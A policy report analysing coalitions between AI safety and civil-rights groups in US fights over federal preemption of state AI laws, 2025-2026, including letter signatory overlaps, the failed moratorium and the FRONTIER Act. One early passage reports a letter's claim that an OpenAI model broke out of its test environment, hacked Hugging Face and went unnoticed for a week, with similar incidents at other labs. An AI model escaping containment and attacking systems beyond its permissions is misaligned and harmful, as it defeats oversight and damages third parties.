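No large civil-rights organisation signed the letter, and they had little reason to, since it does not mention discrimination. It lists whistleblower protection and chatbot safety for children as other measures that deserve attention. These are the two subjects on which the safety groups had already found partners. The letter's request for a federal floor would help protect state discrimination laws, but only as part of a general defence of state powers.

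The civil-rights organisations had sent their own letter on 14 September, about AI in financial services. Its nine signatories included the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Legal Defense Fund, UnidosUS and the National Fair Housing Alliance. As Common Cause and others (2026) explain, section 10509 of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would let firms get exemptions from financial laws while testing AI products. A lender could get protection from enforcement even if evidence showed that it had unlawfully refused mortgages to Black applicants. Reports to Congress could not name the participating firms, so outsiders would struggle to find out who the tests had harmed.

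No AI safety group signed that letter, although it used one of their arguments. The signatories pointed out that an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had not noticed for a week. They cited similar incidents with models from Anthropic and Meta. They argued that Congress should not suspend the rules for tests on real borrowers if developers cannot contain their models in a supervised test.

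The argument is stronger politically than analytically. The test environment in a laboratory is a technical barrier around a model, while the one in section 10509 is a legal exemption for a firm. A credit-scoring program can discriminate without escaping from anything. But any exemption of this kind relies on companies quickly noticing when a test goes wrong, and the incidents undermine the assurance that they will. The passage also shows that civil-rights lawyers were following frontier incidents closely enough to use them in a dispute about mortgages.

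### How much do the lists overlap?

The Jaccard index measures how much two lists overlap. It is the number of organisations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index is 0% if the lists have nothing in common and 100% if they are identical.

Only Common Cause signed both September letters. One letter had 20 signatories and the other had nine, so 28 different organisations signed at least one. The overlap is 1 in 28, or about 4%.

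For SB 53 and AB 1018, the lists have 48 and 57 names, with eight in common. That makes 97 different organisations and an overlap of about 8%. (It falls to 7% if Tech Oversight California and the national Tech Oversight Project count as two organisations.)

These figures are less damning when compared with those for pairs of bills on the same subject. The table also includes two such pairs, Wiener's two frontier bills and the two California bills on automated decisions.

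| Lists compared | Names on each list | On both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety letter and financial services letter, 2026 | 20 and 9 | 1 | 4% |
| SB 53 and AB 1018, 2025 | 48 and 57 | 8 | 8% |
| AB 1018, 2025, and SB 947, 2026 | 57 and 31 | 9 | 11% |
| SB 1047, 2024, and SB 53, 2025 (Assembly lists) | 39 and 54 | 10 | 12% |

Two frontier bills by the same senator, a year apart, shared only 12% of their supporters. Supporter lists change a great deal from bill to bill, whatever the subject, so an 8% overlap between a frontier bill and a discrimination bill is not much below normal. The identity of the eight organisations that supported both matters more than their number. If four of them had been safety groups, the case for reciprocity would have been far stronger with the same 8% overlap.

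The measure has other weaknesses. It gives lower scores to lists of different lengths. Even if all nine organisations on the financial services letter had signed the other letter, the overlap would have been only 45%. The letters also have so few signatories that one more shared signature would have raised their overlap from 4% to 7%. And a short list may not represent a whole campaign. Potter's *California advocates fight for more oversight of AI* describes an earlier letter, signed by 64 groups, against AI waivers for financial firms.

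The measure also treats silence and opposition alike. The University of California, which opposed AB 1018, counts the same as Encode, which registered no position. The difference would matter to an ethics group, because a coalition can survive a partner's silence more easily than its opposition.

A group's silence may have an innocent explanation, such as division of labour, a small staff or federal tax law, which limits how much lobbying a charity may do and is why many groups have a separate "action" arm. These explanations are convincing for a technical laboratory such as Redwood Research, which rarely supports any bill, but less so for Encode and Secure AI Project, which have paid for lobbyists in several states and campaigned there on child safety.

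Geography partly explains the civil-rights organisations' silence on SB 53. The Leadership Conference and the Legal Defense Fund, both national organisations, are not listed as supporters of that bill, but they are not listed as supporters of AB 1018 either, even though discrimination is their main concern. State and local groups, such as Equal Rights Advocates and Fair Housing Advocates of Northern California, supported AB 1018 instead. The September letters are a fairer comparison because they went to the same two Senate leaders in the same week, and an organisation could sign both, as Common Cause did.

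## How did the groups fight the 2025 attempts to block state AI laws?

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, and President Trump then tried to do so by executive order. Both AI ethics and AI safety groups fought the attempts in Congress. Some of them signed the same letters, but no safety group signed the civil-rights organisations' main letter, and the letters that Encode led were mostly about children.

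### The moratorium, from the House to the Senate vote

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium in the budget bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. A House committee approved the moratorium on 14 May 2025, and the full House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May.

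*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the exceptions to the moratorium. States could keep laws that mainly help companies to deploy AI, laws that apply to technology in general, and criminal penalties. The moratorium's definitions were very broad, with "automated decision system" covering almost any statistical process that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence a decision. Haykel judged that the moratorium would probably void Illinois's law against discrimination by AI in employment and would also block frontier bills such as SB 1047 and RAISE.

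The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs, but the Byrd Rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget. So in June, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal funding. States that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million in new money from BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband in places without it.

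BEAD had already set aside about $42.5 billion for the states. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, argues that Cruz's revised text probably put that money at risk too. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, accepted the provision and then reopened the decision. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that the next version put a state's share of the $42.5 billion at risk only if the state took some of the new money.

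This design would have put the most pressure on rural states, many of them Republican. According to Obsolete, Montana and New York were due similar sums from BEAD, but the money equalled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's.

On 29 June Cruz agreed a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, until then the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops AI tools from copying musicians' voices without consent. But exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a condition that laws written specifically to restrict AI might not have met.

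Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the evening of 30 June and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The amendment passed 99–1 shortly after four the next morning, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

The margin understates support for the moratorium. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that the Senate was unofficially split 50–50 that evening, until Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, backed the amendment. The other Republicans waited for Trump to endorse the compromise but gave up when he didn't, and even Cruz voted to delete the provision. Alvarez also attributes the defeat to poor drafting and the constraints of a budget bill, and doubts that nearly all senators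 oppose a ban on state AI laws.

### Who signed with whom

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised the letters that did most to bring the two camps together. On 19 May, it sent House leaders *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), signed by about 140 organisations. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, UnidosUS and the National Fair Housing Alliance signed alongside Encode and ARI. DAIR also signed. Its founder, Timnit Gebru, had helped write the 2023 reply to the pause letter.

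Most of the letter is about present harms, such as biased health-care decisions, deepfakes, and chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors. One sentence, however, lists harms ranging from rent-setting and civil-rights violations to cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. So civil-rights organisations and DAIR signed a letter that gives catastrophic misuse as a reason to keep state laws. This was a small concession, because the sentence is about people misusing AI, which is easier for a sceptic to accept than a machine escaping control, and the letter does not mention extinction.

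The Tech Oversight Project and the action fund of the Center for American Progress joined the signatories for the Senate version of 25 June. Demand Progress (2025) and its co-signatories told senators that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable."

The civil-rights organisations also wrote to senators on their own. On 12 June, the Leadership Conference, which represents more than 240 national groups, sent a letter with 60 signatories, including itself, the ACLU, the NAACP and the Legal Defense Fund. Encode and ARI did not sign, nor did any well-known safety group. The signatories pointed out that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by facial recognition were Black. They also described software that had led landlords to reject qualified Black and Latino renters and had cut disabled people off from public benefits. They defended Colorado's AI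 Act by name, but they did not defend any frontier bill or mention catastrophic risk.

Twenty-eight of those 60 organisations also signed the Demand Progress letter to the Senate. That is an overlap of about 16% by the Jaccard index, compared with 12% between the supporters of California's two frontier bills. But almost all the shared organisations are civil-rights, labour, consumer and privacy groups, so the overlap shows how well connected the ethics side is and is little evidence either way about its ties to the safety side.

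Encode ran the third set of letters with groups that work on children's issues. On 21 May, it led a letter with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. Common Sense Media (2025) reports that 77 organisations signed it. The same four groups led another letter in late June, which Encode (2025) says had more than 140 signatories. According to Encode AI, its five letters that summer also represented more than 850 parents.

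The last of the big letters went out on 30 June, in response to the compromise. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* lists the letter first in a collection of objections. Its signers included the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the NAACP, Data & Society, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. It is one of the few documents signed by both a leading existential-risk group and a leading civil-rights group, but it deals with children's safety and artists' rights, which are not the main concern of either group.

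| Letter | Signatories | Safety groups or allies on the list | Present harms named | Catastrophic harms named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, 19 May and 25 June | About 140 organisations | Encode, ARI | Discrimination, harm to children, biased health care, deepfakes | Cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological weapons |
| Leadership Conference, 12 June | 60 organisations | None | False arrests, housing bias, lost benefits, denied health care, fraud | None |
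| Encode and partners, 30 June | Over 130 organisations and individuals | Encode, ARI, FLI | Harm to children, copying of artists' voices | None |

Demand Progress, from the ethics side, mentioned biological weapons in its letters. Encode left them out of its June letters, although it was sponsoring a frontier bill in California at the time. It came closest to frontier policy when it mentioned whistleblower protection in the letters of 21 May and late June. The omission was sensible lobbying, since Encode needed the votes of Republicans who cared about children and distrusted technology companies. But it means that the letters do not show parents' groups endorsing the safety camp's view of AI.

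Some of the contacts continued after the fight. Utah representative Doug Fiefia and Smartphone Free Childhood US both signed the 30 June letter. Seven months later, Fiefia introduced HB 286, and Smartphone Free Childhood US spoke for it in committee. ParentsTogether's campaigning arm also signed the letter, and the group later helped to organise New York parents behind the RAISE Act.

The groups also worked together to organise a letter from state legislators to Congress, which took more effort than signing one. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names Encode, ARI, Common Sense, the Transparency Coalition and Mothers Against Media Addiction among the organisers. The letter had 260 signatories from every state, and Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption* counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. From the letter,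 Encode highlighted the dangers to children online, older people targeted by scams, and patients.

ARI also ran a petition with Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen, which had more than 60,000 names by mid-June, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). No large civil-rights organisation was named as an organiser of either effort. As on the frontier letter of September 2026, the safety groups' partners on the ethics side were consumer and child-safety groups.

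State officials had their own reasons to object. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May to defend laws on AI-generated explicit images, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. Nearly all these officials pointed to harms that their voters could already recognise.

### What defeated the moratorium

Democrats were expected to oppose the moratorium together, so defeating it would take about four Republican votes. Several accounts give most of the credit to other conservatives. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), an Associated Press report, describes weeks of pressure from Republican governors, state legislators and the Heritage Foundation. According to the ACLU, seventeen Republican governors had signed a letter against the provision, including the governor of Blackburn's state, Tennessee.

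Nguyen mainly credits the podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis. They spent 30 June attacking the compromise on Bannon's programme. Davis said 3,000 listeners had contacted their senators 9,000 times. He also urged Trump's aides to keep the president quiet, and Bannon called Blackburn to offer support if she backed out of the compromise.

Both men had an obvious interest in claiming the victory, and Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. But Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief lobbyist and a former aide to the Senate majority leader, told Nguyen their account was basically right. His word carries some weight because his own side could have claimed the credit.

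The advocacy groups seem to have mattered at two moments. The first came when Cruz added the broadband condition and groups quickly warned that states could lose the whole $42 billion. Their warnings brought closer scrutiny from the parliamentarian, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). The final text limited the risk to states' funding.

The second was the compromise. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published an analysis on the Sunday night showing that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that other groups took the analysis to Senate leaders on the Monday. Blackburn said afterwards that there were "problems with the language". Her explanation fits the advocates' account better than Bannon's, though a senator who wanted out of an unpopular deal would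 also have welcomed a legal reason.

Transformer concludes that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the work of Encode, ARI and the Institute for Law & AI. That seems fair, but it is much harder to show that cooperation between safety and civil-rights groups made a difference. The civil-rights groups had most influence with Democrats. Advocates told Obsolete that they were working hard to keep every Democrat on side, but few people doubted they would succeed. Among Republicans, the association may even have been unhelpful, since Cruz blamed the defeat partly on "radical left-wing groups".

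The safety groups probably needed the other opponents more than the reverse. Transformer bets that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Parts of the industry had asked for something similar. Obsolete reports that the trade group TechNet had suggested pausing state laws on frontier model development until national standards existed, and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to override state restrictions on model development. Such a ban would have left hiring laws, deepfake laws and the ELVIS Act alone, so most of the governors, musicians and parents who wrote to Congress would have had no obvious reason to write.

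### The defence bill and Executive Order 14365

The administration returned to the idea within a month, when its July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. More than 140 groups objected the same day, according to Demand Progress' *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025).

In mid-November House leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill. Trump endorsed the push the next day. Within two days Demand Progress had gathered more than 250 organisations behind another letter. The passage quoted in Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) repeats the May sentence about civil rights, cyberattacks and biological weapons word for word. Reusing the sentence saved effort and suggests that nobody objected to the wording, but it also means that the second letter is not new evidence of agreement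 on the dangers of AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reported a similar mobilisation on its side in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. More than 290 state legislators signed a new letter, and faith leaders, whistleblowers and unions sent their own. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision but said Republicans were still looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

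This defeat is weaker evidence of the coalition's strength than the one in the summer, because outside a budget bill, preemption would probably have needed 60 votes in the Senate, including several from Democrats.

On 11 December, Trump acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and financial pressure. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the commerce secretary to publish a review of state laws that conflict with the administration's aims, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. It also threatens some of the states' federal funding, as Common Dreams (2025) reported.

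JD Supra's *A Closer Look at the President's Latest Executive Order* notes that the order uses a Colorado law as its example of rules that could force developers to build in "ideological bias". This makes a discrimination law the order's most explicit target. The administration has made exceptions for child safety, which a Secure AI Project analyst later invoked in Tennessee. Such exceptions give parents' groups less reason to fear the order than civil-rights groups have.

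The two camps seem to have responded separately. A few hours before the executive order was signed, the Leadership Conference (2025) held a press briefing with the attorneys general of New York and New Jersey and the head of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and called on Congress to pass the AI Civil Rights Act. Several civil-rights organisations then issued a joint response, the Lawyers' Committee's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States*, in which Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference dismissed the order's exceptions as "hollow carveouts".

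On the frontier side, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, promised to fight the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*. The order may have made a joint campaign less useful, because there was no vote to win and a state's attorney general would have to defend its laws whichever camp had asked for them.

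### Why a ban with nothing in return unites almost everyone

An advocacy group has reason to oppose preemption if it values the state laws it would lose more than what Congress offers in return. The moratorium offered nothing in return, so any group that valued even one state AI law had reason to fight it, regardless of what that group thought of the laws other groups supported.

Some of the moratorium's supporters had foreseen the problem. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who promoted the moratorium in the House, had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium too blunt, even though it would have freed his company from state rules. He warned that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

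TechEquity could oppose the ban to protect rules on tenant screening while FLI opposed it to protect frontier AI bills, and both would ask the same senators to delete the same paragraph. The two camps would have sent the same letters whether they had reconciled or still distrusted each other and wanted to keep their own laws, so the letters are weak evidence for either explanation. They do show that the hostility of 2023 was no longer strong enough to keep organisations such as DAIR and Encode from signing the same letter.

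The Blackburn–Cruz compromise came closer to testing the alliance, because it offered child-safety groups and musicians a separate deal, which they turned down. Common Sense Media strongly opposed the new text, and the 30 June letter had well over a hundred signatories within about a day. The signatories' main complaint was that the exemptions would not work, and ARI said the same in its own statement. A group loses nothing by refusing a defective offer, but if Cruz had written a working exemption for children and artists, their advocates would have had to choose between their own laws and those of their partners. Blackburn, at least, had been ready to accept such a deal.

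A few groups had ruled out that kind of bargain in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation said it opposed any language imposing a moratorium on state AI laws, and the Leadership Conference asked senators in its letter to remove the provision entirely because edits could not fix it. These commitments are firmer, but they concern a moratorium, not every form of preemption.

The two camps had already set different conditions for accepting federal preemption in general. In the joint response published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Wiley rejected any ban on local laws as long as there were "no federal safeguards to speak of". The Leadership Conference wanted the safeguards in the AI Civil Rights Act. Haykel wrote in ARI's paper that preemption is "not necessarily harmful" and could spare small companies the cost of complying with many different laws, provided that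 Congress enacted a national framework with similar public benefits. Both positions are consistent with the joint letters, but a federal law could easily satisfy one camp and not the other.

Soon after the Senate vote, Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, wrote in *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era* that she welcomed the new "solidarities", but that agreeing on what to oppose was easy and the harder question was what the groups wanted. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* predicted in December that the industry would have to concede far more in its next attempt. It did, and the federal proposals of 2026 paired preemption with safety duties for frontier developers, which ARI and its allies had wanted much more than the Leadership Conference had.

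## What happened when Congress offered frontier safety rules in exchange for state powers?

In 2026 two House members drafted a bill that offered AI safety groups much of what they had sought in the states, in exchange for blocking some state AI laws. No well-known safety group accepted the first version. Several praised a narrower second version, which would have overridden few state laws other than those on frontier AI. Large civil-rights organisations continued to reject any preemption of state laws.

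### The White House framework and the search for a Democrat

On 20 March the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions lists child safety, free speech, innovation and workforce readiness among the priorities, along with targeted preemption that would leave states their general power to protect the public. That list includes neither discrimination nor catastrophic risk. The privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

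The politics changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national-security risks began to talk about balancing innovation and safety, and even considered licensing frontier models before release. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had promoted the 2025 moratorium, had been looking for months for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts did, and wrote that she supported the bill because of Mythos.

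Advocates tried to stop the deal while it was still being negotiated. On 21 May the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 46 other organisations wrote to Trahan, urging her to leave the talks and promise publicly not to support any federal AI bill that preempted state law. Encode and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) signed, alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of People with Disabilities and many child-safety groups. The letter named a Massachusetts ban on deepfake revenge pornography and several "Kids Code" laws on the design of online services as threatened state laws, but it named no frontier law.

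Encode and FLI thus promised to refuse a bargain before seeing its terms, to defend laws that mattered mainly to their partners. That was a stronger commitment than signing another letter against a moratorium that offered them nothing. The signatories did offer to help Trahan write a federal baseline that let states go further.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before any bill is introduced. The draft was 269 pages long, and two more members from each party joined in releasing it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

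The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, much as California's SB 53 does. The framework had to explain how they judged catastrophic risk, protected their models from theft and handled dangers from models used inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also covered incident reporting, whistleblowers, workforce training and AI literacy.

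The draft's largest addition to the state laws was a system of licensed auditors, which it called independent verification organisations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office that evaluates AI models, would have become a regulator with $100 million a year. It would have licensed the auditors, written rules on their conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements for their work.

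Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who works on catastrophic risk, explains why this mattered by comparing it with Illinois. Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and no state agency has clear authority to write detailed rules. Auditors can therefore compete for customers by being lenient, which would be risky if a federal regulator could revoke their licences. In California, he says, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general safety framework. The state cannot demand more, but the federal Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality.

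The draft had its own gaps. Bullock found no clear way to make a company act on an auditor's recommendations. The whistleblower section protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, but California law already protected them. The section did not cover employees who reported a serious danger that broke no law. Bullock still thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI anyone had proposed.

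### Why critics feared the word "development"

In return, the draft would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still have regulated how people used AI, and laws that applied to technology in general would have survived. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The same document also listed two other California measures that would be blocked, a law requiring developers to summarise their training data and part of a law on watermarks.

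The draft blurred the line between development and use by defining development to include choosing training objectives, changing a model's parameters, and evaluating before release whether the model met safety or capability thresholds. A clear line would have made the trade fairly narrow, since most discrimination laws regulate use.

Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* sets out the critics' argument most fully. If a state forbids chatbots to have sexual conversations with children, the critics say, the most reliable way to comply is to train the model differently. Because training is development, a company could argue that the state has in effect regulated development. It could say the same about a ban on software that refuses loans because of race. Critics of AB 1064, California's 2025 bill on children and chatbots, had already complained that it would force companies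 to change how they trained their models.

A company could avoid enforcement without winning in court, because a state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case rather than spend years litigating the meaning of one word. The Tech Oversight Project's *Preemption Poison Pills, Big Tech's Failing LGBTQ+ Safety Record* gave the same warning about chatbot rules.

Bullock thought "specifically regulating" was a relatively narrow phrase, but no existing preemption law used it, so nobody could confidently predict how courts would read it. An ordinary ban on housing discrimination would almost certainly have survived, because it applies to landlords whether or not they use software. A state law requiring developers to test hiring models for bias before selling them would have been more likely to be preempted, because testing before release was part of the definition. It was reasonable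 to worry about new laws written specifically about AI, but fears that the draft would abolish civil-rights law were exaggerated.

### Who rejected the draft

The ethics side objected at once. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "disastrous" and said it did nothing about discrimination in housing and employment, consumer fraud, AI companions or deepfakes. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* that the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". Zamaan Qureshi of Design It For Us, the youth campaign that helped Encode organise its letter for SB 53, warned that the draft would undo years of work to protect consumers and young people.

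Unlike Haworth's partners in the child-safety and civil-rights movements, safety groups would have gained something in return for preemption, but they still refused. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preempting the states would be a "generational mistake" and described state legislators as a backstop for families when Congress stalled. His group had already begun running advertisements in Massachusetts against a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that the states already did far more on child safety and consumer protection.

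Carson and Steinhauser also had selfish reasons to refuse. The draft would have displaced three frontier laws their side had fought for, and barred states from passing stronger ones for three years. But both men spoke publicly about harms their side did not specialise in.

The Tech Oversight Project also released surveys from the two sponsors' districts. In Obernolte's district, 56% of respondents opposed his efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic risk, and 63% in Trahan's took a similar view. The polls are weak evidence of what voters think, because an advocacy group commissioned them and "weaken" is a loaded word. But they are some evidence of the Tech Oversight Project's own concerns, since it chose to ask about catastrophic risk when it could have asked only about chatbots and children.

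### The letter of 18 June

Two weeks after the draft appeared, more than 130 groups signed a letter asking congressional leaders to reject it. Demand Progress organised the letter, as it had the big letters of 2025, according to its *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

The list includes unions such as the Service Employees International Union and AFSCME, civil-rights organisations such as UnidosUS and the National Action Network, and dozens of groups that work on children's issues, music or sexual exploitation. The AI Now Institute, Data & Society and Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of both Californian frontier bills, also signed. The Alliance for Secure AI is the only well-known safety group on the list. Encode, FLI, ARI, Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not sign.

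Those absences may not mean much. ARI did not sign, yet it was paying for advertisements against the deal. Only about half of the organisations on the May letter to Trahan signed again in June, and Fairplay, Oakland Privacy and Greenpeace USA were among those that did not. Encode and FLI may have felt that they had already stated their position, and may also have wanted to keep talking to Trahan, whose office was collecting suggestions for a rewrite.

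The text gave safety groups little reason not to sign it. Its signatories complained that the draft would not make any company keep a dangerous product off the market, and their first example of behaviour a state might want to forbid was helping to build a bioweapon. They asked Congress to "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." They also thought the draft's useful parts, such as rules for auditors and enforcement by state attorneys general, could pass on their own merits without preemption.

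### The case for making a deal

Some people in the safety camp thought that last point was naive. During the 2025 fight over the defence bill, the Institute for Law & AI had argued that preemption could pass through the ordinary process only with the votes of about seven Democratic senators. Republicans would therefore have to offer real federal rules in exchange, an opportunity for anyone who had waited years for them. On this view, a Republican Congress would pass a federal safety law only if states gave up powers in return.

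Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave what is probably the best reason for trading state powers for federal safety rules. He argued that the federal government needed to build regulatory capacity, meaning people and institutions that understand frontier AI, before an emergency. Bullock credits him with this point and argues that AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Serious regulation may then be necessary, and only the federal government has the money, expertise and constitutional authority to carry it out. An agency cannot acquire technical competence in a few weeks, so Bullock concludes that Congress should start building one now, even if its first rules are modest.

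The administration gave an example of the alternative on 12 June, when it used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 out of alarm at the model's cyber capabilities. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock leaves open whether the decision was right, but he objects that officials had to improvise it from laws written for other purposes, without due process for the company.

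Even so, he judged the June draft harmful on balance because its preemption was too broad. He proposed what he called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would replace state laws on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reporting with stronger federal rules on the same subjects, and leave all other state laws in place. He predicted that most of the safety community would support such a bill or stay neutral, and that child-safety advocates might do the same.

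ARI and the ethics groups disputed the case for a deal. Public Citizen's J.B. Branch objected that the states would lose their powers at once, while many of the federal safeguards existed only as plans. Federal capacity also depends on who runs the agency, and Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had shown little interest in AI safety. He answers that a weak agency with good legal powers could still become useful after a scare. That is plausible, but the states could not fill the gap in the meantime. ARI later wrote in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal yet required a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years.

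The disagreement is largely about time. Waiting for better terms is very risky for someone who expects a catastrophe within two years. People who work on hiring discrimination gain nothing from the capacity argument, even if it is sound, because the new agency would not have worked on hiring. In this case, waiting brought a better offer from the sponsors seven weeks later.

### How the FRONTIER Act narrowed the trade

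Obernolte and Trahan announced the FRONTIER Act on 21 July and introduced it two days later as H.R. 9925. They kept the parts of the June draft that dealt with frontier models and the Commerce Department and dropped most of the rest. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of duties:

- Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on its capabilities and risks before or at release, and report critical safety incidents.
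- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development during the previous three years would also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and undergo an annual audit of its compliance.
- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge continuously whether its safety practices were good enough.

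Under the third tier, the verifier would judge the framework itself, which addressed the main weakness of the Illinois audits. Verifiers would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, with a hearing and court review. None of the three state laws gives a government that power. Suspension under this tier would also have been the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds, which was a response to the improvised action against Fable 5.

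However, the bill set a low bar for acceptable mitigation. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines it as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that test, a company that expected its model to cure diseases could accept substantial risk. Regulators could also raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it, even though better methods may let developers build dangerous models with less computation.

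The preemption clause now covered transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. They kept their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchasing. This was close to the one-to-one trade that Bullock had proposed.

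| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Any law specifically regulating the development of an AI model | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | Permanent |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
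| Whistleblower protection | Only for reporting a violation of federal law | None |

The sponsors had narrowed the preemption but also made it permanent. They had left some doubt about whether it covered existing state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes "new" obligations as only those that states adopted later, but Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, which were already law.

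A court might also stop states from requiring outside audits of developers for bias if the words "catastrophic risk" limited only the transparency rules. The 2025 version of California's AB 1018 included such a requirement. Trahan's summary suggests that the sponsors did not intend to block these state audit requirements.

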